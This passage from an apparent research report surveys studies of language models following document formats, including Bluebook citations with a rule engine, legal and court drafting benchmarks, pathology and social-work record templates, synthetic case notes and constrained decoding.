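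More than a third of the citations were still wrong. Accuracy stayed at 10.5 percent for citations to electronic statutes. For citations to court filings, it rose from 45 to 85 percent in court documents but stayed at 5.4 percent in law reviews. Turning on reasoning in addition to supplying the rules helped only modestly.

The 2025 version used a simpler method, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a complete public-domain version of the rules (about 90,000 tokens). Its score rose from 71 to 77 percent. The later gain was more than three times as large, but the model, grading and tasks had all changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from selecting the relevant rules.

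### Extracting the facts and formatting them in code

The most successful method takes the formatting away from the model. It uses a *rule engine*, ordinary code that takes structured facts and writes them out in the required form. A citation goes through three steps:

1. The model reads the description of the source and picks one of 47 citation types, such as a case or a statute.
2. The model fills in a record for that type. It receives a *schema*, which is a machine-readable list of the fields and the kind of value each may hold, along with two to nine examples. Its instructions tell it to write names in full, leave out formatting and add nothing that the description doesn't contain.
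3. The rule engine abbreviates the names, arranges the parts, and adds the punctuation and typeface.

For *Kelo v. City of New London*, a 2005 Supreme Court case about the taking of private property, the record and the result look like this:

| Field | What the model enters | What the engine writes |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | Susette Kelo, et al., Petitioners v. City of New London, et al. | *Kelo v. City of New London* |
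| Volume | 545 | 545 |
| Reporter | United States Reports | U.S. |
| Page | 469 | 469 |
| Court | Supreme Court of the United States | Nothing, because "U.S." already identifies the court |
| Year | 2005 | (2005) |

The model doesn't have to apply the rules for abbreviating the reporter or for when to name the court. Splitting the work this way would also suit the housing note, where code could write the date and the closing sentence. Systems for clinical and casework records already use similar pipelines.

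With the engine, the average score of the six models rose from 42.6 to 75.0 percent. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 85.5 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 22.7 to 77.0 percent, well above the best score that any model achieved from memory. An office that uses an engine may therefore not need the most expensive model. The average improved for every type of source:

| Type of source | From memory | With the engine |
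|---|---|---|
| Case, short form | 72% | 100% |
| Federal statute, print | 60% | 89% |
| Legislative document | 49% | 88% |
| Case, basic citation | 53% | 77% |
| State statute, print | 47% | 74% |
| Book, article or other secondary source | 44% | 73% |
| Regulation or other administrative source | 39% | 71% |
| Court filing | 18% | 67% |
| Statute, short form | 57% | 63% |
| Statute, electronic | 7% | 58% |
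| Case with later history | 30% | 39% |

To trace the remaining errors, Dahl and Martínez ran the engine alone on correct records for the same tasks, and it got every citation right. GPT-5.6 Sol and the engine together had failed on 21.1 percent of citations because the model's records had the wrong type of source or the wrong information in a field. A developer can check a record for such errors field by field. Besides a better model, clearer field descriptions or more examples might also prevent some of them.

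The perfect score is weaker evidence of how the engine would handle new citations, because the researchers developed the engine alongside these tasks and corrected some of the expert answers along the way. The corrections changed no model's score by more than about half a point. A separate test on 228 citations from *Harvard Law Review* footnotes provides better evidence. The engine scored 98.2 percent, with four errors, which is a very good result but covers only law-review form.

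Kimi K3's results show how the design can fail. The company hosting the model did not check the model's records against the schema, so more of them had malformed or misplaced fields. For cases with later history, Kimi K3 got 34 percent of citations right from memory and none with the engine. Its overall score for court documents fell slightly, from 63.2 to 60.4 percent. A program should check every record before the engine uses it.

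### How far the citation results go

Exact matching counts typeface errors, which makes the engine's advantage look larger than it would be for an office that only needs readers to find the source. If typeface is ignored, GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 67 percent from memory. The engine adds typeface automatically, so the combined score would probably not rise much above 78.9 percent, and the gain would be roughly 12 points instead of 37. Kimi K3, at 70 percent from memory and 53 percent with the engine, would probably do better without the engine. The 37-point gain is the relevant one for a law review, where typeface is part of the rule.

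The study also provides little evidence about how well models do when they reason at length. Five of the six models ran only without reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium reasoning setting. Its small gain may not apply to other models or to longer reasoning. None of the four methods let the model look up rules for itself or check its draft with a program. The results therefore support using an engine over a single quick answer, but they don't show how an engine compares with a capable agent that has the manual and time to check its work.

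Even the best result, with 85.5 percent of citations correct, leaves a lot of checking. If errors are independent, a short brief with ten citations has about a 21 percent chance of getting them all right. With only the rules in the prompt, accuracy is 63.1 percent and that chance drops to about 1 percent. A lawyer who already has the facts in structured form can skip the extraction step and avoid most of the errors.

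Some lawyers and scholars already use software to format their citations. Epps's *Bluebook Style* offers free Bluebook formatting rules for Zotero, a program that stores the details of sources and generates citations from them.

An engine also has to be updated when the rules change. The study used the 21st edition of the Bluebook, but the 22nd came out in May 2025 with "hundreds of edits", according to Goodson Law Library's *Bluebook 22d Edition Now Available* (2025). The new edition adds a signal, "contrast", and substantially rewrites the rule on electronic sources. According to WisBlawg's *New 22nd Edition of The Bluebook Adds Tribal Law Citation Rules* (2025), it also has a new rule for citing the law of Tribal Nations, with a table of all 574 that are federally recognized. A programmer has to code and test each change, whereas someone who puts the rules in a prompt can just attach the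 new pages.

Many courts add their own variations. Access to Law's *Citation Software* points out that citation rules differ among courts in the fifty states, which makes programmers' work harder. An engine that follows the Bluebook could still produce the wrong form for a state court. Such an engine is most worthwhile for an office that writes many documents under one stable set of rules.

### Filling in a legal template

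Citations are a small part of a legal document, which may also have prescribed headings, declarations and standard wording. People increasingly use AI to write these other parts. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1 percent of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18 percent in 2026. Such software makes errors, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

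Software for producing whole legal documents has existed since the 1980s. It asks the user questions and puts the answers into a fixed template, following rules about which sections to include. LawHelp Interactive, an American service for people who need legal help, has produced more than a million document packages a year this way for the last several years. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) notes that these systems produce well-formatted court forms but don't help people write long passages, such as an account of domestic violence.

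They tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could do that part. The model received a flawed draft and instructions for the document, asked questions to obtain the missing facts, and wrote a corrected version. The test used five drafts for each of three documents. The corrected versions met the instructions for all five letters to a landlord, four of five sales contracts, and only one of five employment agreements.

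The employment agreement was the only document with a fixed template. It had five slots, one of which determined whether the agreement included a section on seminar days. The model found all the missing facts, but its questions also covered details that the template had already fixed, such as the number of seminar days, and it then changed the locked text to fit the answers. It once applied the seminar-day condition incorrectly. The result comes from an old model and only five drafts, but it shows why a model that writes a good letter may still be a poor choice for filling in a form. Ordinary template software would have left the locked text unchanged, and later methods can force a model to copy contract clauses word for word.

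The landlord letters also contained a milder error. The text was supposed to be part of a larger claim, but the model wrote a complete letter with a formal greeting and "Sincerely" at the end. Lauritsen and Westermann counted these drafts as compliant, though a stricter grader might not have.

### A draft that the examiner could not grade

To file a case in India's Supreme Court, a lawyer must be an Advocate-on-Record, which requires passing a special exam. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) tested models on three of the exam's four papers. They left out the fourth, on drafting, after a pilot in which a certified examiner marked one court document written by Gemini 2.5 Pro "not evaluable".

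The examiner listed many formal defects. The heading naming the court and the parties was missing or malformed, and the requests to the court were not in the prescribed order. The affidavit and the signature blocks were missing or in the wrong place. The draft cited the wrong numbers for the Court's rules, formatted citations inconsistently and included an incorrect statement about fees. It also lacked page numbers, line numbers and proper margins.

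A word processor can add margins and line numbers to any text, so their absence is weak evidence about the model. A template could supply the heading and signature blocks. The wrong rule numbers and the incorrect fee are more serious, because catching them takes legal knowledge. The model had no template software, and the only formatting instruction in its prompt was to follow proper legal format, so the pilot didn't test whether it would follow the Court's template.

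The pilot's one draft and one examiner are too little evidence to show the limits of AI drafting, and the model it tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from 2025. Juvekar and colleagues argue that the pilot is enough because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent model on the other exams. The pilot is better evidence that a document can fail completely on form before anyone considers its argument.

On the three papers that they did grade, five certified advocates compared each model's answers with those of the top human candidate, without being told which was which. These are the average scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

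| Paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 68.4 | 81.6 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Leading cases | 62.4 | 74.4 |

Juvekar and colleagues call the result on leading cases a statistical tie, but only one of the five graders gave the two scripts equal marks. The other four scored the human's script 12 to 18 points higher.

The graders complained of an "AI-sounding" tone, broad introductions that restated the question, and long general paragraphs where examiners expect concise points. The researchers' prompts told the models to "be verbose", which partly explains the length. Better evidence of a default habit is that some answers opened with a phrase such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record", although the prompt had forbidden such commentary.

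### Tests that grade legal drafting but not its form

Newer tests cover complete pleadings and judgments, but their scores show little about form. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models write Chinese complaints and defenses from clients' disorganized accounts, in 40 tasks with about 23 grading criteria each. GPT-5 earned 68.5 percent of the available points, Gemini 3 Pro 66.1 percent and GPT-4o only 17.9 percent. GPT-5.2's published average is 68.6 percent, but that doesn't match its scores of 58.3 on complaints and 63.4 on defenses.

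The criteria cover formal standards as well as facts, claims and legal strategy. The published scores combine these, so they don't show how well a model followed the rules of form. The tasks also test legal judgment, and one common error was obeying the client too readily, for example by drafting a lawsuit for someone who had no right to bring it. Better instruction following would not fix that error and could make it worse.

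*ChJGBench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese court judgments, does not test the most rule-bound parts. It divides a judgment into six parts, gives the model the first three, including the header, and grades only the reasoning and the ruling. It excludes the footer as "largely formulaic". This makes sense for a test of legal reasoning, but a high score would not show that a model can produce a judgment in the form the court requires.

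Other projects do grade form, but loosely. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (2026) trains a model to follow court format and rewards it when its text resembles a real judgment, as measured by BERTScore. BERTScore compares meaning, so a close paraphrase of a mandatory sentence could score almost as high as the exact words. *LegalMidm* (2026) has a judge model rate Korean complaints from 1 to 10 for factual clarity, legal foundation, logical structure and completeness, so a complaint with one wrong heading could still score high on all four.

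In contracts, clauses must also be consistent with each other. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) tests four models on 22 categories of clause, and its criteria include definitions, exceptions and cross-references. A group of language models does the grading, and people review about a tenth of the output. A program could more reliably check some of these points, such as whether a clause refers to a section that exists.

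None of these benchmarks checks a filing against the local rules of a particular court. Such rules are often about as long as the Bluebook's. By Dahl's count, the civil rules of the federal court for central California come to 72,000 tokens and the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to 74,000. They would fit in a modern model's context window, but the citation results give reason to doubt that a model would follow all of them.

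A model can also help by checking a document instead of writing it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for cases in which one side asks to win because the other never responded. The tool searches the case file for evidence that the request meets each of California's requirements, and flags any requirement with too little evidence for court staff. For every recommendation, it highlights the relevant quotation or table in the original PDF so staff can check the evidence before deciding.

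## Clinical and casework records

Doctors and social workers write records for people who were not there, such as a specialist who has never met the patient, a colleague taking over the case, or an auditor checking what the agency did. Templates list what these readers need. They are short compared with the Bluebook, but a model's default style still conflicts with them because models polish the prose, add headings, interpret what people did, and write too much.

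### What the templates require

Stanford's eConsult service lets primary care doctors send written questions to specialists. The specialist has only what the doctor sent and can't ask for a missing test result as they could on the phone. The eConsult team therefore wrote templates for common problems, listing required and recommended information such as history, medications and lab results.

Pathology reports have stricter formats. *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (Kawai, Sakashita et al., 2026) used two formats for breast cancer surgery in Japan: one hospital's own template and the format in the Japanese Breast Cancer Society's reporting rules. Some fields hold measurements, and others hold categories that the pathologist works out from them, such as pT, the stage of the primary tumor, which depends on the diameter of the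 invasion.

Social workers often have to write up the same case in several formats for different readers. Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Social Service with AI*, describe three that two agencies in Southeast Asia use. DIAP stands for Data, Intervention, Assessment, Plan. BPSS stands for Bio-Psycho-Social-Spiritual. The 5Ps are the presenting problem and the predisposing, precipitating, perpetuating and protective factors. In DIAP form, the visit to Ms. R. might look like this:

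| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Cardboard covered a broken kitchen window. The rent ledger showed $640 owing. Ms. R. stated that her employer cut her hours in January. |
| Intervention | The caseworker informed Ms. R. of the right to read her record. |
| Assessment | The caseworker considers the loss of hours the likely cause of the arrears. |
| Plan | The caseworker will call the landlord by 2026-03-13. Ms. R. will bring her pay slips on 2026-03-16. |

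The housing agency's template bans interpretation under "Observations", but DIAP allows it under "Assessment". A remark that Ms. R. seems overwhelmed would break the housing agency's rule but could be legitimate in a DIAP note if the caseworker formed that view. A model given only the facts of the visit has no basis for the remark in either format.

In a BPSS record, a model that tends to write full, balanced answers may fill empty headings with guesses. The visit produced plenty for the social heading but nothing for the biological or spiritual one, so those two should be left blank or marked "not discussed".

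### Forms that ask too much

McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Asking the Right Questions*, tested whether models could write consultation templates themselves. Each of six models received only a specialty and a condition, such as endocrinology and diabetes, and listed the information that a specialist would need. OpenAI's o3 then compared the list with Stanford's template for that condition. It accepted equivalents, such as "TSH" for "thyroid function tests". These are the results for 125 conditions:

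| Model | Share of Stanford's items covered | Length compared with Stanford's template |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.2% | 2.58 times |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.0% | 2.07 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 1.56 times |
| Kimi K2 | 78.2% | 1.50 times |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 1.47 times |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.2% | 1.27 times |

The models that covered more also wrote more, so some of their coverage came from length. To measure this effect, the researchers had a model rank the items in each generated template by importance and cut the list to the length of Stanford's version. Coverage fell to 60.4 percent for o3 and 69.5 percent for Kimi K2. With three more items, Kimi K2 reached 77.7 percent, almost its score with the full list.

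The researchers had tried to prevent this excess length by using a program called DSPy to tune each model's prompt on 20 other templates, with a score that penalized extra length as well as missing items. Even so, the longest templates were more than twice as long as the experts' versions.

Some of the extra items were useful, though. Doctors reviewed templates that o3 had written for 20 new topics and judged 73.1 percent of the items necessary. That is about 18 necessary items per template, while Stanford's own templates average eight items. The topics were different, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A reviewer who considers one item at a time can easily find a reason to keep it. The specialists who wrote the Stanford templates presumably also had to consider whether a busy doctor would complete the form.

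Coverage also depended on the field. It reached 97.4 percent in nephrology but only 61.5 percent in psychiatry, where the relevant history varies more from patient to patient. When the lists were cut to Stanford's length, coverage in psychiatry and pain medicine fell below 45 percent.

This experiment provides little evidence about how well a model fills in an existing form, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. But it suggests that an agency should be wary of letting a model design its template, because an unnecessary field takes up time in every record that follows.

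Even a good form can't supply information that nobody collected. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and recorded a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7 percent of 333 cases, but it met all the requirements, including every necessary question and test, in only 29.4 percent. The benchmark grades consultations rather than documents, but a record based on such a consultation would often have gaps, and a model that always fills in every field could hide them.

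Excess length can be much smaller when a model summarizes a real conversation. An *ambient scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, often in the SOAP format (Subjective, Objective, Assessment, Plan). *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes one that the telehealth company Included Health built for its own clinicians. The scribe's account of the patient's present illness was on average 4 percent longer than the version clinicians filed. But the clinicians started from the scribe's draft, so any surplus text they left in counted as correct, and a note written from scratch might have been much shorter. The figure also measures only length, so a draft with a wrong heading or a banned phrase could still be close to the filed note by this measure.

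### Copying a value and working one out

Kawai and colleagues tested seven open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. In the simplest task, a model received all the facts of a breast cancer case as structured data and had to write them out in the hospital's template. In a harder version, the researchers removed pT and two grades that describe how abnormal the cancer looks, so the model had to work them out from the tumor's diameter and the component scores. A third task used the society's format, which the model had to infer from one sample report and one worked conversion.

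The researchers scored each report by its overlap with the correct text, using F1 on every run of three consecutive characters. Small errors barely lower this score. A 500-character report contains 498 such runs, and one wrong character spoils three of them, so the score is 495 / 498, or 0.994. If all three missing values were wrong by one character each, the report would still score about 0.98.

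The separate accuracy figures for the three values therefore matter more, but their labels appear to be wrong. For Google's Gemma 3, the paper gives 18 percent for pT and 47 percent for all three values at once, which is impossible. In every row, the figure labeled pT is no higher than any of the others, as the figure for all three should be. The labels have probably shifted by one column, and the table below assumes that they have:

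| Model | Hospital template, all values given | Hospital template, three values missing | All three values right | Society's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.987 | 18% | 0.992 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 6% | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 0.999 | 0.987 | 18% | 0.996 |
| SIP-jmed 8x13B | 0.989 | 0.428 | 0% | 0.418 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
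| gpt-oss-20b | 0.997 | 0.991 | 96% | 0.971 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.996 | 0.995 | 100% | 0.990 |

The last three, all thinking models, were far better at working out the missing values. However the labels are read, no other model got any of the values right more than 66 percent of the time. Gemma's reports matched the correct text almost perfectly but usually contained a wrong stage or grade, which a pathologist skimming for format would have missed.

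Most models also handled the society's format well. Their remaining mistakes tended to be in wording that depends on a finding, such as whether the cancer had invaded fat or skin. SIP-jmed, a Japanese model, nearly matched the others on the hospital's template but failed badly on the society's, despite its medical training. The two tasks used different prompts, so the drop doesn't show that the society's format is harder in itself.

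Thinking helped with inference, but it slowed the model and slightly hurt exact copying. On the hospital's template, the thinking version of Qwen3-Next took 119 seconds per report, while the ordinary version took 11 seconds and did almost as well. On the society's format, two of the thinking version's 100 runs hit the five-minute limit. In a fourth task, the models had to turn a finished report back into structured data. The ordinary version recovered every item exactly, while the thinking version matched 95.5 percent. Kawai and colleagues attribute such mismatches to small changes in things like punctuation.

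A hospital may not need a model for either job. Kawai and colleagues note that ordinary programs are faster and more reliable when the mapping from data to template is already known. The three missing values also follow fixed rules, so code could calculate them, much as the legal rule engine abbreviates a case name. The benchmark doesn't test the harder part of real reporting, which is getting the structured data, because its records were generated at random.

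Using a model to tidy a finished report can also introduce errors. In a separate test, the researchers inserted typing errors into 31 real reports and asked the models to correct them. The best model, the ordinary Qwen3-Next, fixed 69 percent of the errors, but about a quarter of its changes were wrong. SIP-jmed dropped or distorted whole phrases or sentences four times.

The hospital also can't assume that its doctors agree on good style. Five pathologists rated the models' explanations of 23 difficult cases, and their agreement never exceeded 0.138 for any one model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement was probably medical, but without a written rule, a model has no single preference to follow.

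### Banning headings by name

Some clinical notes should have no headings. Lopes and Félix (2026), in *LusoClin*, wanted realistic notes in running text for a public collection in European Portuguese. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, on real clinical text, then revised the prompt until the output looked right.

The final prompt specifies one paragraph of ten sentences and 130 words, in running text "without any subdivision". It also bans "'Age: 52'-style sections", repeated sentences, frequent use of the word "patient" and anything other than the note itself. Lopes and Félix added such constraints to correct recurring errors, so the general ban on subdivisions was probably not enough. A model can treat a label followed by a colon as ordinary text, and naming the pattern makes clear that it is banned.

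Even with this prompt, a program had to delete stray numbered points, incomplete sentences and leftover instructions. Across two rounds of filtering, Lopes and Félix also discarded about 3,800 of 100,000 notes, mostly because the notes contained instructions, dialogue or generic descriptions. Lopes and Félix don't report how often the model broke each ban, and a larger model might not need so many bans. The lesson for a specification is to describe the unwanted pattern as it appears in drafts.

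In the same project, the model may also have followed its examples over an instruction that contradicted them. The prompt asked for European Portuguese, but a classifier labeled only about 32 percent of the generated notes European and the rest Brazilian. The sample notes in the prompt were Brazilian, as were 1,000 of the 1,281 documents used for fine-tuning. The classifier may have made errors, and the model may have favored Brazilian Portuguese from the start. Still, if an agency pastes old case notes into a prompt and those notes break its current template, the model may copy them instead of following the template.

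### Case notes with and without structured facts

A study from November 2026 compares a bare instruction with a much fuller description of what a case note should contain. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, wanted to create notes about invented clients, because privacy rules make real ones hard to share. They had access to about 63,000 real notes from a US agency that provides housing-focused case management. Their system works in five steps:

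1. A model on a local computer reads each real note, with names and contact details removed, and records the facts in a schema of 40 fields, such as housing status, barriers and next steps.
2. A program measures how often each fact occurs, how facts change from one note to the next, and features of the writing style.
3. The program uses these patterns to invent the facts of new cases.
4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turns each set of facts into a note. Its prompt also contains information from the client's earlier notes, style settings and a few real notes from a pool of 146.
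5. Other programs check the length, remove prohibited phrases and look for text copied from real notes.

The researchers produced 3,137 notes this way. For comparison, they gave GPT-5.2 the same instruction about documentation style with just a one-line scenario, and collected 162 notes. They then measured how far each set lay from the real notes:

| Measure | Full system | Bare instruction | Ratio |
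|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse structure (JSD) | 0.018 | 0.074 | 4.1 |
| Embedding space (MMD²) | 0.024 | 0.172 | 7.1 |

The discourse measure concerns the job that each sentence does. A program gives every sentence one of 12 labels, such as client report, referral, barrier or follow-up plan. It then compares the share of each label in the real notes, P, with the share in the model's notes, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

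JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of P and Q. KL(P ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × log(P / M) over all the labels, and it grows as P and M become more different. If the real and generated notes have the same mix of sentences, the JSD is zero. As an invented example with only two labels, suppose clients' responses make up 30 percent of the sentences in real notes and 10 percent in the model's. Their share in M is then 20 percent, and the JSD is about 0.03 with natural logarithms.

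For the embedding measure, a model called an *encoder* turns each whole note into a list of numbers. Notes with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they lie close together in embedding space. Lin and colleagues then calculated the squared MMD, the same comparison of average similarities that Nieth and colleagues made with 67 grammatical counts.

The difference in the number of notes does not explain the result. When the researchers drew random samples of 162 notes from the full system's output, the average distances were 0.020 and 0.024, still far below those for the bare instruction.

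The cause of this distance is much less clear. Lin and colleagues caution that they compared a complete system with a sparse prompt and did not isolate any single component. The structured facts, style settings and real examples all changed at once, and so did the content. The full system's facts roughly followed the agency's caseload, while the one-line scenarios combined visit types, problems and services without regard to how common they were. Some of the distance may therefore come from notes about unusual events rather than from how the model wrote them.

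An agency would start from a real visit, so it wouldn't need invented facts. It could test the schema, the style settings and the examples by giving a model the same facts several times, adding these one at a time, and checking the drafts against its template. Comparing the drafts with old notes would be a poor substitute, because only 33.6 percent of the real notes were in the past tense throughout, and 56.5 percent mixed tenses. A model that imitated them perfectly would usually break the housing template's past-tense rule.

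### Where the full system still differed

GPT-5.2's writing habits remained visible even with all this guidance. The share of sentences about referrals was 3.7 percentage points higher in its notes than in the real ones, and the share about clients' responses was 6.1 points lower. Real caseworkers also stayed on one subject for longer. In their notes, a sentence had the same label as the one before it 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.6 percent in the generated notes. The model tended to give each point one sentence, while a caseworker may spend several on what a client said. The style instruction, which favored short sentences with a single purpose, may be partly responsible.

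A classifier using the encoder's output ranked a real note above a generated one 96.6 percent of the time. With only 16 surface features, such as punctuation and variation in sentence length, it did so 82.2 percent of the time. Word count alone did little better than chance, at 55.4 percent, so punctuation and rhythm distinguished the notes better than length did.

A judge model found that the notes conveyed 91.7 percent of the concrete facts in their records, such as housing status and documents, and contradicted 3.8 percent of all the facts it checked, mostly the type of visit. For example, the paper's sample note describes a follow-up, but its fact record lists an intake visit. The true error rate could be higher, because the judge did not check for invented claims outside the schema and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones.

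The sample note also shows that interpretation can come from the facts given to the writing model. The client's record has a mood field with the value "angry_irritable", and the note says that the client "arrived irritable". That phrase would violate the housing template. The right remedy is to have the schema record what the client said or did, rather than to give the model better instructions.

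Lin and colleagues mainly tested the notes' usefulness by training a program on them to identify a client's most urgent need. A program trained on the full system's notes reached 83 percent of the score of one trained on real notes, compared with 51 percent for one trained on notes from the bare instruction. But the full system supplied about twelve times as many training notes. With equal numbers of notes, the figures were 56 and 51 percent, so most of the difference came from quantity.

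The generated notes never shared more than eight consecutive tokens with the examples in their prompts, which should reassure agencies that want to use real notes as examples. However, eight tokens can still include a name or a date, and the researchers had removed identifying details from the examples.

### What eight caseworkers looked for

Lin and colleagues also interviewed eight social workers from settings such as hospitals, schools and a mental health court. The useful notes they described had seven elements:

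- the reason for the contact
- what the client reported, preferably attributed to the client
- what the caseworker did
- how the client responded
- barriers, such as missing documents or a waiting list
- next steps for both of them
- a link to earlier notes

The invented housing template has no place for barriers or links to earlier notes, so a model could follow it perfectly and still leave a colleague without important information. The full system was also weak on some of these elements. Only 16.4 percent of its notes had next steps in their fact records, compared with 42.2 percent of real notes, so the prose could hardly supply them.

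Seven of the eight preferred a detailed set of notes to a briefer one. The other, who works in disability services, preferred brevity because it protects clients. Others also warned that unnecessary detail about immigration, mental health or drug use can harm a client if the record is later disclosed. A model that writes too much in casework records can therefore harm clients as well as waste the reader's time.

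The social workers then tried to tell real notes from generated ones. Four of them independently gave the same clue: AI writing is too polished or says too much. Real notes, they explained, have abbreviations, fragments and missing apostrophes because caseworkers are busy. The clue worked on longer notes but failed completely on a short one:

| Note | Length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 152 words | 7 of 8 |
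| Real | 134 words | 7 of 8 |
| Generated | 73 words | 1 of 8 |

There was only one note of each kind, so length may not be the only reason for the difference. But a supervisor who relies on polish to spot AI drafts will probably miss the short ones, and the median real note at this agency had only 66 words. Polish isn't a violation unless the template forbids it. No sensible specification requires missing apostrophes, so adding errors to make a draft look human would not make it follow the specification any better.

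All eight participants endorsed the generated notes for training new staff, but none endorsed using them with real clients. The notes describe fictional people, so this result shouldn't be read as a judgment of AI drafting. Three participants supported using the notes as documentation aids. The sample is small, and several participants had ties to the agency that supplied the real notes.

### Tools for social workers

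Tan and colleagues tested drafting more directly. After workshops with 27 practitioners, they built a prototype on GPT-4 Turbo. A social worker pastes in rough notes and picks a format, such as DIAP or BPSS, from a menu. In May 2024, 24 other practitioners tried it on anonymized files from their own cases.

The workers liked the formatting. The prototype followed structures such as the 5Ps consistently, and three workers said that they could copy and paste its reports. One report was too long, and in another case the prototype misunderstood a nickname. The most serious complaint was that it sometimes played down or left out safety risks, which the agency puts first in every assessment. One worker who had entered a case of family conflict asked, "Where is the violence?"

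These are impressions of an old model, and the study did not count errors. They fit the pathology results, though, because in both cases a document can have every heading and still lack the most important fact. None of the 5Ps is specifically about danger. If an agency requires safety risks at the top, its template needs a field for them, and the field should state explicitly when the caseworker found none.

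Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MedSWFlow*, break the work into smaller steps. Their open-source program helps hospital social workers draft case plans. It first sorts the referral into five groups of facts: medical background, family context, psychosocial problems, resources and constraints, and the reason for the referral. If something is missing, the program marks the gap instead of letting the model guess, which would also be the right treatment for an empty BPSS heading. A model then works through six stages:

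1. assessment
2. problem analysis
3. goals
4. interventions
5. risks
6. evaluation of the planned effects

Each stage has its own prompt and passes its output to later stages. Goals, for example, must be observable and have a time frame, and each intervention must name who will do what and when. The program assembles the results into an assessment form and a service plan for a social worker to review.

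Because the stages are separate, a reviewer can trace a bad recommendation to the stage where it began. A wrong assessment affects every later stage, so the best time to review is after the first one. The risk stage mainly covers problems with the plan itself, such as services that turn out to be unavailable, so an agency worried about violence should add a separate field for it. Mao and colleagues describe the design but leave the expert ratings of its plans to a companion study, so the description alone is not evidence that six prompts produce better documents than one.

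Official bodies have so far paid more attention to workload than to the form of the records. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* lists support for case recording among the most common AI tools in the profession. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, reviews possible uses and risks but is not a trial. It cites a survey in which 350 social workers reported working an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with families.

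The same report lists over-recording as a cause of unnecessary work. AI could worsen this problem even if it speeds up record writing, because a longer note takes the writer almost no extra effort, but every later reader has to read it.

Councils may not notice if AI transcription tools misrepresent people in social work records. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about the tools. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many said they saved time, but that assessments of the tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the researchers' warning that the tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences.

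A council could check for this with little extra work by keeping the unedited drafts. It could compare a sample of them with the template, rule by rule, to see which rules the tool breaks, and then with the filed versions to see which of those errors social workers miss.

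## Constrained decoding and exact copying

Constrained decoding, also called *masking*, prevents some template violations that checking a tool's drafts would reveal only afterward. At each step of generation, software blocks every token that would break a formal grammar or schema, so the model cannot write "March 9, 2026" where the template requires "2026-03-09".

### How masking works

The software needs a *grammar*, which is a formal description of every acceptable document, or a schema that it can convert into one. A simple grammar for the housing note might look like this, where "text" stands for any prose:

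```
note    = "Contact" visit text "Observations" text
          "Client statements" text "Actions" text closing
visit   = "The caseworker visited " name " at home on " date "."
date    = year "-" month "-" day
closing = "The caseworker informed the client of the right to read this record."
```

Generation then works as follows:

1. The software compiles the grammar, once, into a machine that can tell which characters may come next at any point.
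2. As the model writes, the software tracks its position in the grammar, such as "inside a date, after the year".
3. It compares that position with the model's whole vocabulary and sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, updates the position and returns to step 3, until the grammar allows the document to end.

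Suppose the note has reached "at home on", and the model gives "March" a probability of 70 percent, "2026" 28 percent and "2025" 2 percent. The mask removes "March", and the other two add up to 30 percent, so "2026" rises to 28 / 30, or about 93 percent, and "2025" to about 7 percent. The mask guarantees the format, but the year could still be wrong.

In the closing sentence, the mask allows only tokens that continue the required text. A model that would reproduce the sentence 82 percent of the time without the mask does so every time it gets that far. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking does not guarantee that generation finishes. If the note hits a length limit first, the closing sentence will be missing, so a program should still check the result.

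Masking adds little overhead. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested two common engines on five small models. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4 percent. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the models by 9 to 13 percent.

### What a grammar can express

Three of the housing template's six rules fit a grammar well, and they are the same three that a program can check:

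| Rule | What a grammar can enforce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed headings, in order | The headings and their order | The text under a heading is empty or irrelevant |
| Closing sentence, word for word | Every character | The caseworker never told the client |
| Dates as year-month-day | The format | The date is wrong |
| Client statements attributed to the client | An opening such as "Ms. R. stated that" | The fact came from the landlord |
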